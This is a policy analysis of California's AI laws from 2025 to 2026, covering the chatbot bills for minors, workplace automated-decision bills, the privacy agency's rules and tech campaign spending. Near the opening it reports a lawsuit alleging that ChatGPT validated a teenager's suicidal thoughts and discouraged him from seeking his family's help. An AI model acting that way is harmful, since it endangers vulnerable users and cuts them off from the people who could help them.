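On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. He could have signed both, and *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the two legislators supported each other's bills and hoped he would. By then, though, some industry groups were presenting Padilla's bill as the acceptable alternative to Bauer-Kahan's.

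Both bills were responses to teenagers' deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a staff analysis updated after the veto, describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. In Florida, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III had died after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, testified for SB 243 at several hearings, according to Senator Padilla's office.

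### What each bill required

The table compares the signed text, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), with the vetoed one, from AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025).

| | SB 243 (law) | AB 1064 (veto) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Any that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue |
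| Users protected | Everyone, with extra duties for users the company knows are minors | Under-18s; from 2027, anyone the company hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Main duty | Have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Offer minors only chatbots "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harmful conduct |
| Other duties | Tell minors they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, take reasonable measures against sexual content | None |
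| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general can seek $25,000 per violation; harmed children can sue, including for punitive damages |

AB 1064's six kinds of conduct were:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from getting help
- encouraging illegal activity or harm to others
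- sexually explicit interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety
- putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards

SB 243 requires companies to take certain steps, while AB 1064 would have made a chatbot's availability to minors depend on what it could do, even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. SB 243 has a large gap, because a company that never finds out its users' ages has no special duties to minors.

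The milder bill was broader in one respect, because it covers any chatbot capable of meeting social needs, while AB 1064 applied only to chatbots with all three listed features.

### How SB 243 became the milder alternative

The July 2025 version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping people engaged (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025). Chatbots would have had to disclose to users of all ages that they were artificial, before every interaction and again every three hours. Early versions also required outside audits.

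The Assembly removed or narrowed all of this in amendments dated 4 September. It also delayed the start date and exempted some video games and smart speakers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the amendments "significantly narrow the requirements".

Newsom's office had consulted on the latest changes, according to two people cited by Lima-Strong, who doesn't report which changes it wanted. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support for SB 243 just before its final passage. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress came to support SB 243, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network kept opposing both bills. CCIA evidently changed its position late, since Senate staff still listed it as an opponent on 10 September, six days after the amendments.

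In a 2026 letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), TechNet wrote that legislators had removed the audits "following industry engagement" about the burden and the risk to proprietary information. TechNet was arguing against new audits, so it had a reason to present the question as settled. Even so, a direct statement from one of the lobbying groups is better evidence than is available for most amendments.

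Industry pressure explains the other changes less well. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the engagement rules and even the suicide protocol restricted speech and might be unconstitutional. Courts had already blocked two California laws on children's use of the internet, so legislators had reason to be careful regardless of what the companies wanted.

AB 1064 had shrunk too. A July version covered other AI products besides companion chatbots, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064*. Common Sense Media and its allies said that Bauer-Kahan accepted a narrower bill because of the state's fiscal problems. (The Department of Justice estimated the cost of enforcing it at about $500,000 or less.)

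Newsom could veto AB 1064 more easily because he had SB 243 to sign. If AB 1064 had been the only chatbot bill to reach him, a veto would have left him with nothing to offer parents who had lost children. He devoted a paragraph of his veto message to what SB 243 would do. The trade associations that embraced SB 243 could likewise oppose AB 1064 without seeming to oppose all regulation.

Once passed, a milder law can also delay a stricter one. TechNet argued in 2026 that the Legislature couldn't yet judge whether SB 243 was working, because companies don't start reporting under it until July 2027. But Padilla always saw SB 243 as a base for later laws, which it became, and he did not write it for the industry.

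### Would AB 1064 have been a ban?

Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He said teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and couldn't do so if the state kept it from them. A coalition led by CCIA had also written to legislators that the bill "effectively BANS" under-18s from general-purpose AI.

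The phrase "not foreseeably capable" gives this argument some force. A language model's replies vary, and a determined user can sometimes get around its safeguards. A developer can make harmful replies rare but can't rule them out. On a strict reading, no chatbot covered by the bill could have met the condition.

The rule on accuracy was also awkward, because a company would have had to guess how a court would apply it. Opponents asked whether a chatbot would have to tell a seven-year-old the truth about Santa Claus, or tell a child bluntly that a sick parent would die. These examples are a little unfair, since a gentle or evasive answer doesn't necessarily validate a false belief.

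However, the condition applied only to chatbots with all three features in the definition. A company could probably have kept a general chatbot available to minors by switching off its memory of past conversations or stopping it from asking unprompted questions about feelings. Teenagers would have lost some personalisation but could still have used the chatbot for homework or translation.

CCIA (2025) thought the definition would be harder to avoid. In its letter asking Newsom for a veto, it pointed out that the bill didn't define "emotion-based" questions, so even asking whether a user needed anything might count. The bill's exemption for research and technical assistance wouldn't have helped ChatGPT either, because it covered only systems designed "solely" for those purposes.

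The bill therefore didn't ban minors from using AI, and Newsom's phrase "total ban" overstated its direct effect. But he wrote only that it "may" lead to a ban, and some companies might well have excluded minors to avoid the risk of large penalties. Character.AI announced its own ban on under-18s about two weeks after the veto, following several lawsuits.

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) described AB 1064 as requiring chatbots to meet "fundamental safety requirements" before companies offered them to minors. On this view, a company that can't keep its chatbot from encouraging a child's suicide shouldn't offer it to children, even if preventing that is technically difficult. The sponsors' argument is strong for the worst harms but weaker for flattery and factual errors, to which the bill applied the same condition. Attorney General Rob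 Bonta also supported the bill.

Two days after the veto, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office, cited the announcement as proof that AI companies would never regulate themselves. OpenAI had promised erotica only to verified adults, so the criticism depended partly on how well the company could check ages.

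### The budget as an argument for the veto

In its letter to Newsom, which the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet co-signed, CCIA also estimated that the bill could, in the worst case, cost the state between $2.7 billion and $40 billion of tax revenue a year by the end of the decade. It took forecasts that AI will add between 1% and 15% to economic output and applied those percentages to the state's $266 billion of tax revenue. The calculation assumes that California would miss the main economic gains from AI, which is far-fetched for a bill about under-18s.

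CCIA's modest scenario has 2,000 AI jobs leaving California, each with cash pay of $200,000 taxed at 7.25%:

$$2{,}000 \times \$200{,}000 \times 0.0725 = \$29\text{ million a year}$$

Including up to $15 million in lost capital gains tax brings the total loss to as much as $44 million. The arithmetic is right, but the letter doesn't explain why the bill would make companies move the jobs, since moving them wouldn't have exempted a company from it.

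Ten days later NetChoice asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 and four other bills. Its deputy director reminded him in *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025) that money from technology companies had helped the state close a large budget deficit the year before. In these letters, the associations explicitly used the state's dependence on the industry as an argument against particular bills.

There is little sign that Newsom vetoed the bill because of this argument. He didn't mention revenue in his veto message, and he signed another bill on NetChoice's list, AB 1043, which creates a system for devices to send a user's age group to apps.

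### The threat of a ballot measure

AB 1064 had passed by 60 votes to 8 in the Assembly and 31 to 6 in the Senate, more than enough to override a veto. Its supporters turned to the ballot instead. Californians can propose a law by collecting enough signatures, and if voters approve it, the governor can't veto it. The Legislature generally can't amend such a law without voters' approval, unless the measure allows changes.

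Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. If voters pass two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so OpenAI's measure could have displaced the stricter one even if voters approved both.

Suppose a company expects a strict measure to cost it $100 million, gives it a 60% chance of passing and would spend $20 million to fight it. The expected cost of fighting is:

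$$0.60 \times \$100\text{ million} + \$20\text{ million} = \$80\text{ million}$$

The company should then prefer any compromise that costs it less than $80 million. Without the threat of a vote, it might have counted on another veto and offered nothing. The advocates also have reason to settle because a campaign is expensive and they have a 40% chance of losing, which a rival measure increases.

The threat also has a deadline, because sponsors can withdraw a measure only until it qualifies for the ballot, which for November 2026 meant 25 June. In 2018, legislators passed the state's main consumer privacy law within about a week so that the sponsor of a privacy initiative would withdraw the measure before the deadline.

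On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (Common Sense Media, 2026). The measure would have required age checks and parental controls, and banned both advertising targeted at children and simulated romantic relationships with them. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* noted that this was a considerable change for OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064.

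Other child safety groups hadn't agreed to the deal. In March a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". The advocacy group Children Now said the measure had "numerous loopholes" and would be hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold, and the Legislature took up the issue instead in two parallel bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks.

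The measure still influenced the law. Committee staff wrote that both bills built on its framework, so legislators started from an outline that OpenAI had helped negotiate. This gave OpenAI more influence than a company usually gets by asking for amendments. But after June, Common Sense Media could no longer threaten a vote in 2026, and legislators were still negotiating the final text.

### Which parts of AB 1064 became law

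On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The table uses the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| AB 1064 (2025, veto) | SB 1119 (2026, law) |
|---|---|
| Chatbot must be "not foreseeably capable" of the harm | Company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent it |
| Encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating | Kept |
| Encouraging violence or illegal activity | Harm to others kept; illegal activity in general dropped |
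| Unsupervised therapy | Replaced by a rule against diagnosis or treatment, except by regulated medical devices |
| Sexually explicit interactions | Narrowed to obscene and sexual abuse material; simulated romance added |
| Validation ahead of accuracy or safety | Replaced by a rule against excessive praise or flattery |
| Engagement ahead of safety | Replaced by limits on time, notifications and pressure to return |
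| $25,000 per violation | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Actual and punitive damages for harmed children | Actual damages; no mention of punitive damages |

Most of the subjects in AB 1064 are now covered by law, but its central condition was not enacted. Because the law requires "reasonable measures," a company can comply even if its chatbot occasionally fails, so there is little basis for calling the law a ban.

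SB 1119 also imposes duties that AB 1064 did not. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and have outside auditors check their compliance. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a chatbot for only an hour at a time and two hours a day. The law uses SB 243's broader definition of a companion chatbot, so a company with a general-purpose chatbot may have to do more than under AB 1064, though its duties are clearer.

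### Late changes and the four tests

Business groups won several changes between June and the end of August. The June version required annual audits. The final law requires one by 2029 and then generally every two years, and exempts companies with under $500 million in revenue until 2032. TechNet had complained about overlap with SB 243, and legislators deleted that law's separate rules for minors. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce wanted specific prohibitions instead of a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. Legislators made that change, but the new list included a ban on simulated romance, close to what a teachers' union and some child safety groups had wanted.

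Legislators also weakened the duty to warn parents. The June version of the bill required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm. Under the final law, when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the company can connect the child to a crisis helpline instead of notifying a parent. It must try to tell a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. TechNet failed to get the time limits and the audits removed.

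The text test therefore gives clear evidence of influence on the details of SB 1119, as it does for the audits in SB 243. It is less useful for the veto of AB 1064, because although Newsom's reasoning matched the industry's, a reader could reach the same conclusion from the words "not foreseeably capable" alone.

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI contacted Newsom in August 2026 and that amendments on 28 August narrowed families' right to sue. Altman's part in the changes is unclear, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week. OpenAI supported the final bill in a letter to Newsom, praising legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory". Under the June version, companies would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final law lets users aged 16 and over return to stored conversations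 if the company doesn't use them to build lasting profiles. OpenAI welcomed this change in its letter, but that isn't evidence that the company asked for it.

Other explanations also fit parts of the record. Legislators wanted a law that could survive a free speech challenge. Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill in 2026, and he did, which makes his stated reason for the veto more believable.

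Conditions also changed between the veto and the new law, but too many changed at once to isolate the effect of any one. The text was different, OpenAI had switched sides, and 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies about chatbots' conversations with children. As with SB 1047, however, the state had become no less dependent on the industry.

Newsom had also become less worried about bans. On the day he signed SB 1119, he signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to drop "addictive" features for under-16s or to keep under-16s off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged a veto because the law would in effect ban under-16s from social media, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Newsom had made much the same objection to AB 1064. He may have treated the two bills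 differently because he thinks teenagers need AI more than they need social media features such as infinite scroll.

AB 1064's supporters lost mostly time because of the veto. Their bill would have taken effect in January 2026, while SB 1119's main protections start in July 2027.

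## AI in the workplace: employers, unions and the governor

Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions at work, on the same day he vetoed the stricter chatbot bill. A year later he signed SB 947, the successor to SB 7.

Most opponents of workplace bills are organisations that use AI, including employers, hospitals and local governments. A hospital or a city can't move to Texas, so these opponents argue more about compliance costs than about leaving the state. They are spread across every legislative district, unlike the dozen or so companies that build frontier models.

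### The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions

Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020, and the governor appoints two of its five board members. According to its final statement of reasons, the agency formally proposed rules on 22 November 2024 for cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The rules on automated decisions would have covered software that replaced a human decision-maker or substantially helped one to decide. Businesses would have had to tell people about such software and often let them opt out.

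In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that the whole package would cost 52,326 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year, or about $67,000 each, and $1.0 billion a year after that. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), repeated the first-year figure and argued that the new right to opt out went well beyond the agency's job of implementing the privacy law. In February 2025 CalChamber (2025) added that the agency was encroaching on the Legislature's and governor's efforts to strike their own balance.

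The board told its staff on 4 April to narrow the rules. Newsom then wrote that he was "pleased to learn" of this, according to the National Law Review. The business groups had commented before the decision, but Newsom's letter came too late to have caused it. He may have made his views known privately beforehand, and staff were still redrafting the rules when the letter reached the agency.

The May 2025 draft no longer regulated AI as a separate subject, and its rules on automated decisions were much narrower. The agency expected these changes to reduce the cost of the automated decision rules by 83%. The chair, Jennifer Urban, described them as "cut to the bone". On 24 July the board voted five to none to adopt the May text unchanged, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

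| | First draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces or substantially helps a human decision-maker | Replaces or substantially replaces one |
| AI as a separate subject | Covered | Dropped |
| First-year cost, all rules | $3.5 billion | About $1.25 billion |
| Ten-year cost, all rules | $10 billion | $4.8 billion |

The ten-year figures come from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, which also reports an estimate of $282 billion in benefits. Most of those benefits come from a reduction in crime that the agency attributes to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether the automated decision rules were worth their cost. The original $3.5 billion figure doesn't help either, because it covered the whole package.

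The narrower definition was probably the industry's most valuable gain. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the definition excluded software that assists human decisions, even though people tend to rely too heavily on it. A manager might, for example, approve every dismissal it recommends. The final rules partly address this problem, because a person's involvement counts only if they understand the software's output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to decide differently.

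Business groups asked for narrower rules and got them, which is fairly good evidence of influence. But the agency also had legal reasons to narrow the rules, since the revision addressed possible constitutional problems with the risk assessments. The remaining duties on automated decisions start in January 2027. According to Mondaq's summary, businesses must then give people notice and a choice before using the software for major decisions on jobs, housing, school admissions, financial services or health care.

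### Failed bills and the veto of SB 7

Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed chatbot bill, had tried to regulate the same kind of software by statute. Her AB 2930 would have required organisations to test automated systems for discrimination before using them for important decisions about people, including on housing and health care. Late amendments limited the bill to employment, and she dropped it at the end of August 2024. She returned to the wider subject in 2025 with AB 1018, which passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate that September. AB 1018 isn't on the governor's list of bills signed on 30 September 2026, his last day to act.

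SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, covered only the workplace. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and from using one to punish union activity or infer a worker's religion, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

Newsom wrote that he shared McNerney's concern, but he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports. He also thought the bill's restrictions were too broad and that it failed to address misuse directly. He wanted to see how well the privacy agency's new regulations worked before enacting another law, according to the CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives.

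The governor's complaint about notices was reasonable. If businesses had to warn workers about every tool, including software that suggests shift times, a worker facing dismissal could miss the warning that mattered. His argument for waiting was weaker. The agency had just narrowed its regulations with his approval, and they wouldn't apply to automated decisions for more than a year. They also didn't cover government employers, because the privacy law applies only to businesses.

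Employers benefited from both arguments for delay. In February, CalChamber told the agency to respect the work of the Legislature and the governor, and in October the governor told the Legislature to wait for the agency. CalChamber and the governor did not necessarily coordinate. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), an official collection of his messages, shows that Newsom also cited duplication in vetoing bills on reports about power cuts and on forest biomass. Because duplication was one of his usual objections, its use in the SB 7 message is weak evidence that technology companies influenced him.

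### Unions and the presidential race

On 4 February 2026, union leaders from California and several other states held a press conference in Sacramento. The leaders, some from Nevada and other states that vote early in Democratic presidential primaries, said Newsom would have to be tougher on AI if he wanted their support in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). Charlie Wishman, president of the Iowa Federation of Labor, said Newsom should expect questions about his record from Iowa union members and voters, the Mountain View Voice reported.

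This was an unusually open use of instrumental power. A company that hopes for a veto has little reason to announce what it will do for the governor in return. The unions stated their terms in public, so readers can compare what they asked for with what they got.

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protects workers "without killing jobs or innovation", according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*. A presidential campaign also gave Newsom a reason to be careful. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Assembly's privacy committee, told students that regulation hurting companies' profits would also hurt the state. "I wouldn't want to be the governor who caused a recession," she said, especially before a run for federal office, according to Briefly's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*. Her remark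 is a rare description of structural power from inside the Legislature, though she was guessing at how a governor would think.

By September the unions had settled on nine bills. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, called them "a floor" in a letter to Newsom, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026). Newsom visited South Carolina, which votes first in the 2028 Democratic primary, that month.

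### What he signed

Newsom signed seven of the nine bills and vetoed two. The table shows those he signed or vetoed on 30 September. Descriptions of the signed bills are based on the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored four of them.

| Bill | What it does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Requires human oversight when employers use software to fire or discipline employees | Law |
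| SB 951 | Requires employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI; state studies AI's effect on hiring | Law |
| AB 1331 | Bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Law |
| AB 1883 | Bans tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems | Law |
| AB 1979 | Keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions | Law |
| AB 2575 | Would have protected health workers who override AI | Veto |
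| SB 903 | Would have banned AI from providing therapy | Veto |

The other two signed bills were probably AB 1609, which requires businesses to connect customers to a human representative within 15 minutes of a request, and a bill on labelling AI-generated performers. Unions for communications workers and actors were among the sponsors of the nine bills.

In February the unions had asked for limits on managers' use of predictive AI, advance notice of layoffs caused by AI, and restrictions on workplace surveillance. They got a law on each subject, though some of the laws are modest. California already banned employers from recording audio or video of employees in restrooms, so AB 1331 adds fairly little. Under SB 951, workers learn why they are losing their jobs, but employers can still replace them.

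Newsom went further to protect jobs in public education. Earlier in September he had signed SB 928, which prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. These protections are much stronger than those most private employees received. The bills were politically easier because teachers' and faculty unions sponsored them and the employers are public bodies that can't leave the state.

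Annette Bernhardt, who directs the technology and work programme at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called the laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy". She told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there had previously been no rules on employers' use of electronic monitoring and management by algorithm, and that there was much more to do.

### SB 947 compared with SB 7

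McNerney wrote both SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, and SB 947, which he signed. If SB 947 were as strong as SB 7, Newsom's signature would show that he had changed his mind. The table compares the vetoed text of California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) with SB 947 as signed, using the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

| Provision | SB 7 (2025, veto) | SB 947 (2026, law) |
|---|---|---|
| Firing and discipline | Employer may not rely solely on software | Same |
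| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice that software is in use | Required in advance | No requirement |
| Notice after a decision based mainly on software | Required | Required |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months of data used | Description of the data used |
| Banned uses | Include breaking employment law and punishing workers for exercising their rights | Much the same |
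| Main provisions begin | January 2026 | July 2027 |

The bill became weaker in ways that answered some of Newsom's objections. Dropping the advance notice requirement resolved his complaint about innocuous tools, since employers no longer have to tell anyone that they use scheduling software. But an employer that relies mainly on software to fire someone must explain this afterwards.

The exclusion of contractors is more serious. SB 7 covered "deactivation", in which an app company closes a driver's or courier's account. SB 947 still covered it on 10 June 2026, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Later amendments removed the word and changed "worker" to "employee" throughout. Many people who work through apps are contractors, so the law excludes some of the workers most likely to lose their income because of a decision by software. The change helps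 app companies, but the bill's successive texts don't show whether they asked for it.

SB 947 also lost some of its earlier provisions. Senator Jerry McNerney's first announcement, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, promised "independent verification" of decisions made with the help of software and a ban on using personal information to predict what workers would do. By August, his *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* was describing the requirement simply as "verification". Early versions would have let workers sue for damages, but the law leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The commissioner was originally required to enforce it but can now choose whether to do so.

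One amendment made the bill stricter, by changing a $500 penalty into $500 per violation. Even so, an employer that improperly fired 200 people would face civil penalties of only about $100,000 if each dismissal counted once:

$$200 \times \$500 = \$100{,}000$$

Prosecutors can seek other remedies too, but a large company might find the penalty alone cheaper than paying managers to review each case properly.

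SB 947 still covers a lot of software. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that represents employers, notes that the bill's definition includes tools that help people make decisions, even if nobody markets them as AI, and that the bill applies to public and private employers of any size. For firing and discipline, it therefore restores much of what the privacy agency had cut. If a warehouse's software recommends firing a slow worker and the employer relies mainly on that recommendation, a person must find other information to support it.

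The unions also protected their own bargaining position. A collective bargaining agreement can waive the law only in explicit terms, so an employer that wants an exemption has to offer the union something in return.

Newsom did change his mind on one point. In 2025 he had wanted to assess the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions before enacting a new law, but he signed SB 947 three months before those rules were due to take effect, when nobody could yet have assessed how well they worked. Some of his other objections disappeared because the bill's text was weaker, but that doesn't explain why he stopped waiting.

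### The two vetoes on health care

AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding an AI tool's recommendation. It would also have barred defendants who made or used such a tool from avoiding liability by blaming a worker for failing to override it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The California Nurses Association and the state labour federation sponsored the bill. Doctors, hospitals, health insurers and life science companies opposed it.

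The California Hospital Association and its allies told senators in a letter that clinicians already kept full oversight of care and that the bill would create new liability and risks to patients. David Simon, the association's spokesperson, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician who wrongly overrode a tool and harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care. A nurse who fears punishment may follow a bad recommendation, but hospitals also need to be able to discipline nurses who repeatedly ignore good ones.

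Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day, so he accepted that professionals should make the final decision. The vetoed bill would have added rules on who could be punished or sued when something went wrong. Those rules would have made it more expensive for hospitals, and its opponents included doctors, whom voters may trust more than technology companies.

SB 903 is harder to explain by organised opposition in the Legislature, because it passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, argued that only trained professionals should provide therapy. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas without enough mental health providers, according to his office's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. This shortage makes replacing therapists with software more tempting, but a ban could leave some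 people with no help at all.

### Did labour's pressure offset the industry's?

The unions' pressure probably helped SB 947 become law. Their demands were specific, they came between Newsom's veto of SB 7 in October 2025 and his signing of SB 947, and most of them became law in some form. Public opinion seems a weaker explanation, because a Gallup poll published the month before the veto had already found that 80% of Americans wanted AI regulation even if it slowed innovation. However, fear of losing jobs to AI may have mattered more to voters in 2026, and AI companies were less popular after that summer's security incidents, so the timing also favored the unions.

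The unions only partly overcame the opposition. They secured laws on the subjects they chose, but employers won concessions in the final text of SB 947, which covers fewer people, does not let workers sue and takes effect later. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state federation, said that SB 947 "should be a stronger bill". Shuler said that opponents had spent millions of dollars trying to defeat the package, but did not say how much they had spent against each bill.

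Newsom also vetoed bills on pensions and working from home that same month, which angered some unions, according to *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* (Walters, 2026). The unions' threat to withhold support therefore didn't give them control over his decisions. An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

Unions can exert this pressure because they have paying members, staff in Sacramento and affiliates in the states that choose presidential candidates. Few other groups affected by AI have similar resources. Job applicants, for example, may never learn why software rejected them, and they don't form an organisation afterwards. SB 947 covers employees who face discipline or dismissal but not job applicants. A broader law on automated decisions could protect tenants and borrowers, but they are also poorly organised compared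 with the institutions that make decisions about them.

The potential victims of a catastrophic accident are even harder to organise, because nobody knows who they would be. Safety groups can argue on their behalf but can't offer a governor millions of members' votes. Rules on how companies secure unreleased models, or use them internally, also have little to do with most people's daily lives.

A bill can still become law without the support of a large membership organization. On the day he signed the workplace bills, Newsom also signed AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they order. He presented it as a way to keep powerful biological tools from people who would misuse them. Gene synthesis is a much smaller industry than AI, so he had less economic reason to hesitate.

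## Campaign spending by technology interests in the 2026 elections

Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California legislative races in 2026, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Much of the money went to helping moderate Democrats beat more progressive, union-backed opponents. At least nine of the favoured Democrats won.

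### Capped donations and unlimited spending

California law limits an individual's donation to a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election. A group known as an independent expenditure committee may spend any amount on an election if it doesn't coordinate with the candidate.

In the summer of 2025, Meta put $20 million into its own new committee to support candidates who wanted fewer AI rules, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending*. A month later, it gave up to $5,900 directly to each of 20 incumbents from both parties. Those donations totaled at most $118,000, less than 1% of what it had put into the committee.

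Outside money can affect AI law by helping to elect candidates who already prefer light regulation, which leaves companies less need to lobby them later. It can also frighten sitting legislators, including those in districts where a committee never spends. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, showed how this might work in 2024, when it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's US Senate primary, which she lost. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a national pro-AI group, hoped to match Fairshake's success.

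### The main groups and their motives

CalMatters found that total spending on legislative races had passed $128 million by 29 October, up from $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. Technology money helped fund five of the ten biggest-spending committees. The table uses Wolffe's figures for the first two groups and CalMatters' for Meta's committee. The national figures come from *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

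| Group | Main funders | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and Tim Draper | $24 million spent | Elect moderate Democrats to the Legislature |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million spent | Elect moderate Democrats and some Republicans to the Legislature |
| Meta's own committee | Meta | $20 million received in 2025 | Elect candidates who favour fewer AI rules |
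| Leading the Future | Investors Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | $140 million, nationally | Elect pro-AI candidates, mostly to Congress |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | $80 million raised, nationally | Support AI regulation |

Grow California and California Leads together accounted for 30% of all independent spending on the state's legislative races.

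Some of this money concerned issues other than AI. Larsen made a fortune in cryptocurrency, and Draper is a venture capitalist known for promoting Bitcoin. Larsen has said that unions have too much sway over the Legislature, according to the union council NBCLC, which opposed his committee. He and Draper say they founded Grow California before a union proposed the billionaire tax, but the tax later became a focus of the group's work, according to *Will Wealthy Crypto Backers Like Larsen And Draper Block California's Tax Plan?*. Fortune (2026) reported that Larsen also gave money to defeat the tax, Proposition 40. Airbnb, another large spender, has an interest in housing rules.

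Meta's committee is the clearest case of spending on AI policy because of its stated aim. Companies told CalMatters that they were only advocating for themselves, as other interest groups do, and unions also spend on elections. Critics called the companies' spending an attempt to buy the Legislature.

Voters often couldn't tell what the donors wanted. By August, the Tech Oversight Project, which favours regulation, had catalogued over 175 advertisements by AI-funded groups nationwide, and most didn't discuss AI as a campaign issue. A win by a candidate these groups supported is therefore poor evidence that voters wanted lighter AI regulation.

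### Assembly District 67

Ada Briceño, a labour leader and former hotel worker, expected to do well in the June primary for a seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. She had the state Democratic Party's endorsement, and her internal polling showed her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a Democratic council member from Cerritos. In California, the two candidates with the most votes in the primary advance to the November election (Greenberg Traurig, *California 2026 Primary Election Results*, 2026).

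Between 9 April and 2 June, outside groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen supplied most of the money. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000, and two cardrooms spent $500,000 to support Briceño. A candidate would have needed about 1,560 donors each giving the legal maximum to raise $9.2 million directly for the primary.

Pulido finished ahead and later won the seat. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido had survived the primary because outside groups and his campaign spent $10 million against her.

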